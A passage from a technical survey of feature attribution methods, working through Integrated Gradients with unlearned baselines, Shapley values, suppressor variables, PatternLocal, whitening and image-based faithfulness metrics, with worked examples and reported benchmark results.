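The previous sections outlined how Choi and colleagues build their baseline. In the unlearning step, the weights $\theta$ move up the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the input $x$, whose label is $y$:

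$$\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, y)}{\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, y)\rVert}, \qquad \eta = 1.$$

Dividing by the gradient's length means that the weights always move a total distance of 1, however well the model fits the input.

The search for a matching input $x + \delta$ then compares the altered model's class probabilities with the original model's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

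$$C(\delta) = \sum_c p_c(x;\hat\theta)\,\log\frac{p_c(x;\hat\theta)}{p_c(x+\delta;\theta)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Each of the ten rounds takes a gradient step and then rescales the result:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - 0.1\,\nabla C(\delta), \qquad \delta \leftarrow 0.25\,\frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

The rescaling can stretch or shrink $\delta$, so the baseline is always 0.25 from the input, even if a perfect match lies closer or much further away. The search therefore mainly determines the direction of $\delta$.

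On a Gaussian mixture with equal spherical covariances, the gradient formula from the previous section gives

$$-\nabla C(\delta) = \frac{\hat m - m(x+\delta)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\hat m$ is the average of the class means, weighted by the altered model's probabilities. The direction depends on which classes gain probability when the model forgets the input. In the previous section's worked example, the class means are $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the input $(2,1)$ has class probabilities 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107. Suppose two altered models both reduce the probability of class 2 to 0.5. Ten rounds of the search, starting from $\delta = 0$, lead to these attributions for the log-probability of class 2:

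| Altered probabilities | Baseline (rounded) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | $(1.8, 1.0)$ | 0.125 | $-0.011$ |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | $(1.8, 1.2)$ | 0.086 | 0.054 |

The input, the original model and the distance are the same in both rows, but the attribution of $x_2$ changes sign. In the second row, class 3 gains the probability that class 2 loses, so the search moves towards the mean of class 3 and ends at a baseline with a larger $x_2$ than the input. The input's smaller $x_2$ then counts as evidence for class 2.

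The altered probabilities depend on how the network's weights represent its function, which can differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose one model represents an output of 5 as a single weight, and another as the product of two weights, 5 and 1. Moving the weights a distance of 1 in the direction that lowers the output fastest reduces it to 4 in the first model and to 0.09 in the second. The method can therefore violate implementation invariance, in addition to the axioms it no longer satisfies because of its distance measure and its model-dependent baseline.

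Georgiev, Park and colleagues also question the idea behind the ascent step. They point out that gradient-based unlearning assumes that forgetting a data point will increase the loss on it but not on the data the model should retain, and they find that this does not always hold in practice.

### The three-Gaussian illustration

Choi and colleagues fit a model with three Gaussian components to the points $(1,1)$, $(2,5)$ and $(4,3)$, then unlearn $(2,5)$ with one ascent step. Their plot has the input on the horizontal axis and the output on the vertical axis, so the model has one input feature and each point pairs an input value with an output value.

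The plot marks four crossings, a to d. For example, a curve with these heights crosses a horizontal line at a height of 2 four times, twice on each of the two taller bumps. Several baselines can therefore match the altered model's output equally well. Choi and colleagues highlight the path from the baseline that their method finds, and compare it with a random baseline. To make the picture clearer, they leave out the rescaling to a fixed distance.

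We can build a similar model to see what such a picture can show. Suppose the original model's bumps have heights 1, 5 and 3 at the three positions, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its output at 2 is 5.04, because the first bump adds a little to the second. Suppose the altered model's output at 2 is 2.

| Baseline | Output on the way to the input at 2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | Rises, apart from a drop of about 0.001 at the end | 3.04 |
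| 2.54 | Rises all the way | 3.04 |
| 3.64 | Falls from 2 to 0.34, then rises | 3.04 |
| 4.36 | Rises to 3, falls to 0.34, then rises | 3.04 |

The curve slopes slightly down to the right at 2, so a downhill search for an output of 2 stops at 2.54. The output rises from there to the input, as Choi and colleagues want. But all four baselines give the same attribution, because with one feature, completeness gives that feature the whole change in output on any path, and the change is the same from every crossing. The illustration therefore cannot show that one path gives better attributions than another.

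A single random baseline also doesn't tell us much about how often random baselines fail. In the reconstructed model, the output rises along the whole path to 2 from any baseline left of 2, apart from the tiny drop, and from any baseline between 2 and about 3.05. If we draw the baseline uniformly between 0 and 5, about 61% of draws give rising output. Choi and colleagues give no such summary for their own curve, but they do report rank correlations for image networks, which are much better evidence.

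The missing distance limit also affects the attribution. At a distance of 0.25, the reconstructed model's baseline would be at 2.25, where the output is 4.12. The attribution would then be 0.92 instead of 3.04, and the baseline output would be twice the altered model's output.

Curve fitting also differs from classification in ways that affect the method's first two steps. If the fit minimizes squared error, gradient ascent raises an output that is already too high and lowers one that is too low. The reconstructed model slightly overshoots its target of 5, so unlearning would raise the peak. A classifier with the usual loss, $-\log p_c$, avoids this problem because the loss rises only when the class probability falls.

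The search also requires probabilities, but the heights of the three bumps do not sum to 1. Choi and colleagues use the outputs of the three Gaussians without stating how they normalize them. One option is to divide each height by the sum of the three. Suppose the altered model differs only in having a lower middle bump, which reduces its output at input 2 to 2. The search then stops at input 1.85, where the original output is still 4.77. This point is not one of the crossings, because the search matches the bumps' shares of the total rather than the total itself.

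### Shapley values as an average over paths

The test by Ward and colleagues uses two input features, so the path can affect the attributions. It compares attributions from a straight-line path with interventional Shapley values, which average Shapley-Shubik attributions over many baselines, usually taken from the data.

For one baseline, the average over the $n!$ orders in which the features can move is

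$$A_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[F(\text{after switching } i) - F(\text{before switching } i)\big].$$

The formula contains no derivatives, so the method also works for models that have none. It evaluates the model only at the corners of the box between baseline and input. With ten features, there are 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 corners.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe IG as following the diagonal of this box and Shapley-Shubik as following its edges. They also connect the two methods by splitting each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and averaging over all orders of these steps. This gives Shapley-Shubik when $m = 1$. As $m$ grows, the paths produced by random orders stay closer to the diagonal, and for smooth models the attributions approach those of IG.

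The plot of land from an earlier section shows the transition. Its value is $s^2p$, with side $s$ and price $p$ both going from 0 to 1. Averaging over all orders gives the price a credit of

$$\frac{2m+1}{6m},$$

which is 0.5 for $m=1$, about 0.42 for $m=2$ and 0.35 for $m=10$, and approaches IG's value of 1/3.

### A straight-line path for decision trees

Ward and colleagues use a classifier made of many decision trees. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and returns a constant value for each resulting region, so its partial derivatives are zero wherever they exist. IG would therefore give every feature zero credit.

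Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, extend IG to such models. For a tree, the method works as follows:

1. Find every point where the straight line from baseline to input crosses a threshold.
2. Sort these points from baseline to input.
3. At each crossing, give the jump in output to the feature whose threshold the line crosses.
4. If the line crosses thresholds of several features at the same point, divide the jump among them with the Shapley formula, using the model's values in the regions around that point.

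Merrill and colleagues justify the third step by replacing the jump with a steep ramp that depends only on the feature being compared. IG attributes the whole rise to that feature, however steep the ramp is. For models with both smooth parts and jumps, such as a neural network combined with trees, the method also adds the ordinary IG attributions from the smooth stretches.

One of their axioms requires attributions to depend only on the model's values near the path. Shapley-Shubik violates it, because changing the model's value at a corner of the box far from the path changes the attributions.

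Suppose a tree returns 1 if $x_1 > 0.6$ and $x_2 > 0.3$, and 0 otherwise. The line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ crosses the $x_2$ threshold first, where the output stays at 0, and then the $x_1$ threshold, where the output jumps to 1. So Generalized IG gives $x_1$ all the credit, while Shapley-Shubik gives each feature 1/2. If both thresholds were 0.5, the line would cross them together and Generalized IG would also give each feature 1/2.

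The example qualifies Ward and colleagues' claim that Generalized IG recovers the Shapley values when a decision tree models a game whose players are either present or absent. With features coded as 0 and 1, the tree above models such a game, in which both players must be present to earn anything. But Generalized IG gives the Shapley values only if the two thresholds coincide. Ward and colleagues use extremely randomized trees, whose candidate thresholds are chosen at random. Averaging over many trees and baselines reduces the effect of any one threshold.

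### The two-cluster experiment

Ward and colleagues drew 300 points from each of two Gaussian clusters, centred at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.4 along the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$ and 0.2 across it. The correlation between the two features is therefore about 0.89 for the two clusters together.

They assigned each point to one of two classes at random, with a probability that depends on its position:

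$$P(\text{class 2}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\!\big(8\,(x_2 - f(x_1))\big), \qquad f(x_1) = 1 - x_1 - \big(4(x_1 - \tfrac12)\big)^{11}.$$

Near the centre of the square, the eleventh power is tiny and the boundary between the classes is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, where the two features have equal weight. Further out, the power becomes huge and the boundary turns almost vertical. The probability of class 2 is practically 1 at $(1,0)$ and 0 at $(0,1)$. Ward and colleagues chose this function "solely to highlight the difference" between the two methods' paths.

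They trained the classifier on the 600 points and explained 20 points on the diagonal that belong to class 2. They then retrained it with 25, 100 or 200 extra background points spread uniformly over a wider area. The background points changed the model but never served as baselines, so the attributions in every case are averages over the same 600 baselines.

The table describes how much credit the first feature got relative to the second.

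| Background points | Interventional Shapley | Generalized IG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About equal | About equal |
| 25 | First feature starts to get more | Smaller increase |
| 100 | Ratio above 2 at its highest | Little further change |
| 200 | Ratio of about 6 at its highest | Still fairly stable |

For Shapley values, the imbalance was greatest at inputs far from the boundary between the classes.

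The experiment concerns closeness to the training data. It does not examine low curvature, because the model has no useful gradients or Hessians. Ward and colleagues do not report whether the output rises along the paths. They show only one background sample of each size, although they expect the Shapley values to depend heavily on which points are sampled when there are only 25.

### Why two empty corners matter so much

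Consider a single baseline at $(0,0)$ with output 0 and an input at $(1,1)$ with output 1. Let the model's output be $a$ at $(1,0)$ and $b$ at $(0,1)$. If $x_1$ moves first, it gets $a$, and if it moves second, it gets $1-b$. The Shapley-Shubik attributions are therefore

$$A_1 = \frac{1+a-b}{2}, \qquad A_2 = \frac{1-a+b}{2}.$$

The ratio between them depends only on $a - b$, the difference between the outputs at the two corners. It is 1 when the outputs are equal, 2 when $a-b$ is 1/3, and 6 when $a-b$ is 5/7. The reported ratios come from averages over 600 baselines, so these values are only a guide to what the classifier learned at the corners.

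The clusters provide almost no data at the corners. The density of the two-cluster distribution at either corner is about 0.08% of its value at a cluster's centre, compared with 42% at the midpoint of the straight line. Without background points, the trees had to extrapolate to the corners from distant data. They happened to do so symmetrically, so both methods initially gave the features equal credit. With background points, the trees learned the difference between the corners, and the Shapley values changed accordingly.

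With the true class probabilities instead of the classifier's estimates, Shapley-Shubik gives $x_1$ practically all the credit for the move from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, because changing $x_1$ changes the class whichever feature is changed first. The large ratios are therefore not errors. IG's straight-line path crosses the class boundary where both features matter equally, so IG gives each about half the credit. Adding background points brought the classifier closer to the true function and the Shapley values closer to their true values. Generalized IG stayed stable because its path mostly missed the regions where the classifier changed.

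Ward and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is better in general. They recommend Shapley values when switching features one at a time makes sense for the problem, and the straight line when there is no clear reason to choose another path, since the line usually stays closer to the data. Whether it does depends on the shape of the data. If the points lay along the bottom and right edges of the square, the path that moves $x_1$ first would stay among them, while the diagonal would cross an empty area.

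### The cost of staying near the data

Mixed inputs are a problem beyond this example. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) notes that inputs combining some features from one case with the rest from another generally lie far from the data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels as dogs. Removing features by blacking out pixels would then distort the explanation for a photograph of a dog.

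Someone can also exploit this weakness deliberately. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes earlier work by Slack and colleagues, who took models that relied only on a sensitive feature, such as race. They changed how the models behaved on inputs unlike the real data, so that the Shapley values gave that feature no credit.

One alternative averages the output over cases that share the known feature values, so every evaluation uses realistic data. However, Taufiq and colleagues show that this can give two correlated features similar credit when the model uses only one of them. They propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which sets features independently of one another, as interventional Shapley values do, but discards combinations outside a chosen region around the data.

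ManifoldShap can still give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose half the data lie very close to $(0,0)$ and half very close to $(1,1)$, and the model returns 0 near the first point and 1 near the second, using only $x_1$. For the input $(1,1)$, the output is 1/2 above average. Interventional Shapley values give this whole difference to $x_1$. If ManifoldShap excludes the empty corners $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, fixing either feature at 1 leaves only cases near $(1,1)$. Each feature alone then seems to determine the output, so each gets 1/4. The method could detect that the model ignores $x_2$ only by evaluating it at one of those corners.

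## Gaussian data with a feature known to be irrelevant

ManifoldShap credited a feature that the model ignored, because that feature was correlated with one the model used. Correlation can also lead a good model to use a feature that has no connection with the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. Suppose a physiological marker indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. Sex alone doesn't help predict who is ill, but it is a suppressor, because a model that also has the marker can subtract the normal level for the patient's sex and so diagnose more accurately.

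### The two-feature model

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features and a label $z$, which is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability:

$$x_1 = z + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2 .$$

The noise terms are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. The second feature is pure noise and independent of the label. The two classes are Gaussian clusters centred at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so the log-odds are linear:

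$$\log\frac{P(z=1\mid x)}{P(z=-1\mid x)} = 2\,(1,0)\,\Sigma^{-1}x = \frac{2}{s_1^2(1-c^2)}\left(x_1 - \frac{c s_1}{s_2}\,x_2\right).$$

Given $x_2$, the best estimate of the noise in $x_1$ is $(c s_1/s_2)\,x_2$. The optimal classifier subtracts this estimate, which cuts the noise variance from $s_1^2$ to $s_1^2(1-c^2)$. The weight on $x_2$ is therefore zero only if the two noise terms are uncorrelated.

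Wilming and colleagues rescale the weights to length 1. With $k = cs_1/s_2$ and $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, the score is

$$F(x) = \alpha\,(x_1 - k x_2),$$

its gradient is $(\alpha, -\alpha k)$, and IG gives $\alpha(x_1 - x_1')$ and $-\alpha k(x_2 - x_2')$. The table shows the results for the input $(2,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, and how often the best classifier is right with and without the suppressor.

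| $c$ | $s_1^2$ | $s_2^2$ | Gradient | IG | Accuracy with $x_1$ only | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $(1, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ | 87% | 87% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $(0.89, -0.45)$ | $(1.78, -0.45)$ | 87% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $(0.70, -0.71)$ | $(1.41, -0.71)$ | 87% | 97% |
| $-0.8$ | 1 | 0.15 | $(0.44, 0.90)$ | $(0.87, 0.90)$ | 84% | 95% |

In the third row, $k$ is about 1.01, so the classifier subtracts roughly half of the reading $x_1 = 2$ as noise. IG attributes $-0.71$ to $x_2$ because of this subtraction. In the last row, the suppressor has twice the weight of the informative feature.

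The IG formula that Wilming and colleagues print contains squared feature values and violates completeness. In the third row, it would give $x_2$ an attribution of about $-0.36$. They conclude that IG gives the suppressor a nonzero attribution whatever the baseline. With the correct formula, the attribution is nonzero unless the baseline has the same $x_2$ as the input.

Choosing another path doesn't help, because the score is linear, so it already has no curvature, and the output rises all the way from $(0,0)$ to $(2,1)$. A nearby baseline can even make the suppressor look more important. The search of Choi and colleagues should find a baseline in the direction of steepest descent here, and with that baseline $x_2$ gets 51% of the change in the third row, with a positive sign.

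### Which methods give the suppressor zero

Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many other methods on the same model. The results depend mostly on what each method measures.

| What the method measures | Methods | Score for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output when only this feature's value changes | Gradient, IG, LIME, partial dependence plots, interventional Shapley values, counterfactual explanations | Not zero |
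| Loss of accuracy without the feature | Permutation importance, pixel flipping | Not zero |
| What the feature adds, averaged over sets of known features | Conditional Shapley values | Not zero |
| How the output varies with the feature across the data | Pattern, FIRM, M-plots | Zero |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs around an input, so on a linear model it recovers the weights. Pattern, a method from 2014, instead computes the covariance between each feature and the output. For the suppressor this is

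$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_2, F) = \alpha\,(c s_1 s_2 - k s_2^2) = 0 .$$

The output is statistically independent of $x_2$, because the classifier removes exactly the part of the noise that $x_2$ predicts. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend Pattern to neural networks, also give $x_2$ zero here.

An attribution method can use the data distribution and still give $x_2$ a nonzero attribution. Conditional Shapley values average the output over realistic cases, but they still compare the output when only $x_1$ is known with the output when both features are known. In the third row of the first table, they give $x_2$ about $-0.13$.

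Shapley values for explained variance may or may not give $x_2$ credit, depending on how we compute them. If we fit a separate linear model to each set of features, the share of the label's variance explained rises from 56% with $x_1$ alone to 78% with both, and $x_2$ gets half of the increase. Wilming and colleagues also consider a version that needs less computation because it uses weights from only the two-feature model. It multiplies each weight by the feature's correlation with the label, so $x_2$ gets zero because it is uncorrelated with the label.

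### Two meanings of importance

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an attribution method should flag only features that are statistically associated with the label, a requirement they call the statistical association property. They start from how people use attributions. A doctor compares a heatmap with medical knowledge, a scientist looks for unknown risk factors, and a bank looks for changes that would make a loan safer. Each of them assumes that the highlighted features are related to the label.

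Their best example concerns protected attributes such as sex or race. A model may use sex to remove the influence of sex from another feature, and an auditor who sees the resulting large attribution could wrongly conclude that the model discriminates. In the third row of the first table, the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.53, but the score is uncorrelated with $x_2$. If $x_2$ stood for sex, deleting it would make the predictions depend on sex through $x_1$.

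Others hold that an attribution should describe the model. In a closely related debate about Shapley values, interventional values are called "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* treats the matter as unsettled, while *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the application. According to *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021), one of the 2020 paper's tests measured how much loan applicants could change their predicted risk by setting a feature to its average, and interventional values were the better guide. The 2021 paper objects that this approach takes the model out of its context, which makes it harder to assess the effect on real populations.

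The two-feature example illustrates the case for describing the model. If a faulty sensor reports $x_2 = 3$ instead of 1, the score for the input $(2,1)$ turns negative and the predicted class changes. An explanation that assigns zero to $x_2$ would hide this weakness.

Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know which features a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones. They object to using the same numbers to draw medical or scientific conclusions. That objection seems right, but it is a reason to add information about the data rather than to remove the suppressor from a description of the model.

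### Why the axioms favour describing the model

The allocation axioms refer only to the model, the input and the baseline, not to the label or the data. In the third row, changing only $x_2$ from the baseline $(2,0)$ to the input $(2,1)$ lowers the score by 0.71, so Sensitivity (a) requires a nonzero attribution for $x_2$, the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues call IG's two sensitivity axioms meaningful sanity checks, but point out that the axioms don't define a correct explanation.

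No method that uses only the model could satisfy the statistical association property. The score $x_1 - x_2$ could come from data in which $x_2$ is a suppressor with $k = 1$. It could also come from data in which $x_1 = z + \varepsilon_1$ and $x_2 = -z + \varepsilon_2$, with independent noise of equal variance, so that both features are equally informative. The function is the same in both cases, so implementation invariance requires the same attributions.

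A method that uses the data can assign zero attribution to the suppressor $x_2$, but if it is complete and linear, it must then violate the dummy axiom. By linearity, the attribution of $x_2$ for the model $x_1 - kx_2$ equals its attribution for the model $x_1$ minus $k$ times its attribution for the model $x_2$. With completeness and the dummy axiom, the first is zero and the second is $x_2 - x_2'$, so the total is nonzero unless $x_2$ matches the baseline.

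Causal Integrated Gradients does this. If we supply a causal graph in which $x_2$ influences $x_1$ with slope $k$, the direct effect of $x_2$ is $-\alpha k(x_2 - x_2')$ and its indirect effect is $+\alpha k(x_2 - x_2')$. The two cancel, so the method returns $(0.69, 0)$ in the third row. But if the model used only $x_1$, the method would still give $x_2$ credit.

Pattern can also credit an unused feature. Suppose $x_2$ carries some of the signal, so that $x_2 = \varepsilon z + \eta_2$. With the variances and correlation of the third row, the optimal weight on $x_2$ is zero at $\varepsilon \approx 0.63$, because $x_2$ then adds no information about the signal beyond what $x_1$ provides. A classifier using only $x_2$ would still be correct in 81% of cases. The model gives $x_2$ no weight, but Pattern gives it 63% as much importance as $x_1$.

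### A nonlinear suppressor and PatternLocal

Covariance with the output is a natural measure for a linear model, but a nonlinear model may use a feature differently at each input. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, illustrate this with two independent signals $u_1$ and $u_2$ and a disturbance $d$:

$$x_1 = u_1 + d, \quad x_2 = u_2 - d, \quad x_3 = d, \qquad y = \operatorname{sign}(u_1u_2).$$

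This is a continuous version of XOR, in which the label depends on whether two signs agree. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ equals $u_1u_2$, so its sign gives the label exactly. Its gradient is $(u_2,\ u_1,\ u_1 - u_2)$, whose component for the suppressor $x_3$ is nonzero unless the signals are equal.

IG with a zero baseline has the same problem. With $u_1 = 2$ and $u_2 = 1$, the output is 2 for any disturbance $d$. IG gives $(1.5, 0, 0.5)$ if $d = 1$ and $(0.5, 2, -0.5)$ if $d = -1$. The suppressor's attribution is nonzero in both cases, with opposite signs.

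PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, applies the covariance idea near one input:

1. Fit a linear model to the network's outputs around the input, for example with LIME.
2. Compute this linear model's output $\tilde y$ for the training data.
3. Weight each training example by its closeness to the input.
4. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with $\tilde y$, divided by the weighted variance of $\tilde y$ plus a regularization constant.

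Gjølbye and colleagues prove that the suppressor gets a score of exactly zero in the XOR example. However, the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, while the method weights examples by closeness. Weighted and unweighted covariances agree only if the weighting is so broad that it hardly favours nearby examples. The table shows the effect of the width for $u_1 = 2$ and $u_2 = 1$. It assumes Gaussian weights, signals and a disturbance of unit variance, and the gradient as the linear model. Scores are relative to that of $x_2$.

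| Width of the weighting | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Very wide | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

A very narrow weighting returns the gradient, so the exact result for linear models carries over only when the method no longer uses the data locally.

The example also shows a problem with defining importance by statistical association. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is associated with the label on its own, because whatever the value of one signal, the other is equally likely to be positive or negative. Under a literal reading of the statistical association property, a method could not flag any of the three features. A definition that counts joint associations would allow it to flag $x_1$ and $x_2$, but would need careful wording to exclude suppressors, which also become informative in combination with another feature.

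#### Tests on images

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 synthetic 64-by-64-pixel images. The label depends on small shapes made of four blocks, so the relevant pixels are known. Smoothed background noise turns pixels near the shapes into suppressors. All the networks reached at least 90% accuracy.

PatternLocal generally beat the other attribution methods on the XOR task and on a task with moving and rotating shapes. On the shapes task with smoothed noise, though, simple edge detectors that ignore the network did about as well or better. The researchers also tuned the methods' settings, including the width of PatternLocal's weighting, against the known relevant pixels, which users with real data can't do.

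Results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The table gives how far the attribution would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, and the share of attribution outside the lesions. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Share outside, scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
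| IG | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |

IG did better than PatternLocal over the whole image. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the highest scores, PatternLocal had the smallest distance, but IG still placed less of its attribution outside the lesions on average, with large variation between images. PatternLocal improved on LIME in every column, and LIME is the fairer comparison because PatternLocal starts from LIME's output.

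### Removing the correlations first

Suppressors work through correlations between features, so another idea is to remove these correlations before training. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five transformations that do this with 16 attribution methods. They used the 8 by 8 pixel versions of four XAI-TRIS tasks, and their classifiers were a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network.

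To relate the results to theory, they also derived the optimal weights for the two-feature model after each transformation. Only partial regression gave the second feature zero weight. It replaces each feature with the part that the other features can't predict, so $x_1$ becomes $x_1 - kx_2$, which is already the optimal score.

Despite this zero, the suppressor still affects the score through the preprocessing, because the new first feature is a mixture of both original ones. If we apply IG to the whole procedure, from the original features to the score, implementation invariance guarantees the same $-0.71$ as before.

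On the images, the ranking was almost the reverse of what the two-feature model suggests. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order, helped least. The three transformations that treat all pixels symmetrically helped most. They brought average scores close to those for images with uncorrelated noise, although the gains varied between attribution methods. Clark and colleagues note that partial regression removes the suppressor only when there are two features. With more, each residual depends on a combination of all the other features.

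Suppressors may not be the only reason attributions on images miss the relevant pixels. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that attributions depend mainly on structural properties of the image that are unrelated to the association between features and label. Scores could therefore improve after whitening partly because the images look different.

### Neural networks on synthetic tables

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested attributions on tables instead of images. Each table had 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. Five or six features determined the class through a linear formula, a nonlinear formula or products of features, and the rest were independent noise. Katakam trained a fully connected network on each table, repeated the experiment with four random seeds, and measured the share of attribution that went to the noise features.

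| Task | IG | SHAP | AGOP-IxG | Equal scores for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24.5% | 16.0% | 6.6% | 75% |
| Nonlinear | 45.3% | 40.9% | 24.4% | 75% |
| Products | 52.6% | 49.6% | 40.2% | 70% |

SHAP here approximates Shapley values. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, multiplies the gradient at the input by a matrix built from the gradients at all training examples, and then by the input's distance from the average. The matrix weakens directions that rarely matter.

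IG's poor results don't show that it misdescribes the networks. Katakam added noise to the class scores before assigning the labels, and the networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training data. A network that has memorized noisy labels may use the noise features. The reference attributions come from the true formula, not from the trained network, so the test can't separate the network's mistakes from those of the attribution method.

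The benchmark also measures how well each method ranks the features, and IG's average rank correlation with the reference was between 0.40 and 0.56. For the two nonlinear tasks, the reference multiplies the true formula's gradient at the input by the feature values. IG averages gradients along a path, so it could disagree with this reference even on a perfect network. The share of attribution on noise features doesn't have this problem, because a perfect network's output wouldn't depend on those features and IG would give them zero.

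The noise features in these tables are not suppressors, because they are independent of the other features as well as of the label. AGOP-IxG would not help with the suppressor in the two-feature model, where the gradient is the same at every input. The matrix leaves that gradient unchanged, so $x_2$ still gets $-0.71$ for the input $(2,1)$. With more training data, a network that learns the true formula should stop using independent noise but keep using a suppressor, because the best possible classifier also uses it.

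## Whether these properties help on trained networks

Researchers can compare attributions on synthetic tables with the formula that produced the labels. Photographs have no such formula, so researchers usually test attributions on trained image classifiers by altering the image and recording how the output changes.

### How the measures work

| Measure | Procedure | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Replace pixels with a fill colour, highest attribution first, and take the area under the curve of the class probability. | Lower |
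| Insertion | Start from an image of fill colour only, restore the pixels in the same order, and take the same area. | Higher |
| Faithfulness correlation | Remove random sets of pixels, and correlate each set's total attribution with the fall in output. | Higher |
| Pointing game | Check whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object. | Higher |
| Class similarity | Compare the heatmap with the one for a random other class, where 1 means identical. | Lower |

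Some researchers also count a small completeness gap as evidence of faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey point out that any method that satisfies completeness passes this test trivially, so the test can't rank path methods.

The fill colour can determine which method scores better on deletion. For the earlier model $F = x_1(1-x_2)$ with input $(1,0)$, IG returns $(1,0)$ from a black baseline and $(0,1)$ from a white one. With a black fill, removing the first pixel drops the output to 0, while removing the second changes nothing because it is already black. The black-baseline attributions therefore score 0.25 on deletion, and the white-baseline attributions score 0.75. A white fill swaps the two scores, and a mid-grey fill makes them equal.

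Real networks show the same dependence. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the fill. For this reason, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates every method with two fills.

An image with many pixels replaced is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because it has lost information. The ROAR test (RemOve And Retrain) addresses this by retraining the network on the altered images, but it then measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used.

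A test also favours methods that perform the same operation it does. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adapts deletion to text by removing 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. It notes that if the test tracked the change in probability, Value Zeroing should in theory rank first, because it scores features by setting them to zero. The paper instead tracks how often the prediction flips, so a higher deletion score is better here.

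*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimizes the insertion score itself. A high insertion score shows that the restored pixels are enough to produce the prediction along that one sequence of images, but not that the network processes the full photograph in the same way.

Measures that remove nothing from the input can also miss failures. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger tested Deconvolution, an older method that passes signals backwards through the network. Its heatmaps were practically the same for every class, with a similarity of 0.9999, and its faithfulness correlation was about zero. Its top pixel still fell on the object 78% of the time, because the method mostly highlights contours. Measuring the similarity between classes reveals this failure, but a method that generated new random numbers for each class would also score well on that measure,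 so no single measure is enough.

### Results for unlearned baselines

Choi and colleagues tested their unlearned baselines on six ImageNet classifiers. The table gives a rank correlation, which measures how consistently the confidence rises along the path (1 means it rises at every step), and the insertion score.

| Network | Rising output: unlearned | IG | Guided IG | Insertion: unlearned | IG | Guided IG |
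|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| EfficientNet-v2-s | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| VGG-16 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Swin-T | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The method scores best on both measures on every network. But as explained in the section on proximity, choosing a nearby baseline to lower the confidence nearly guarantees the result on the first measure. The search finds baselines where confidence is 70% to 95% lower than at the photograph.

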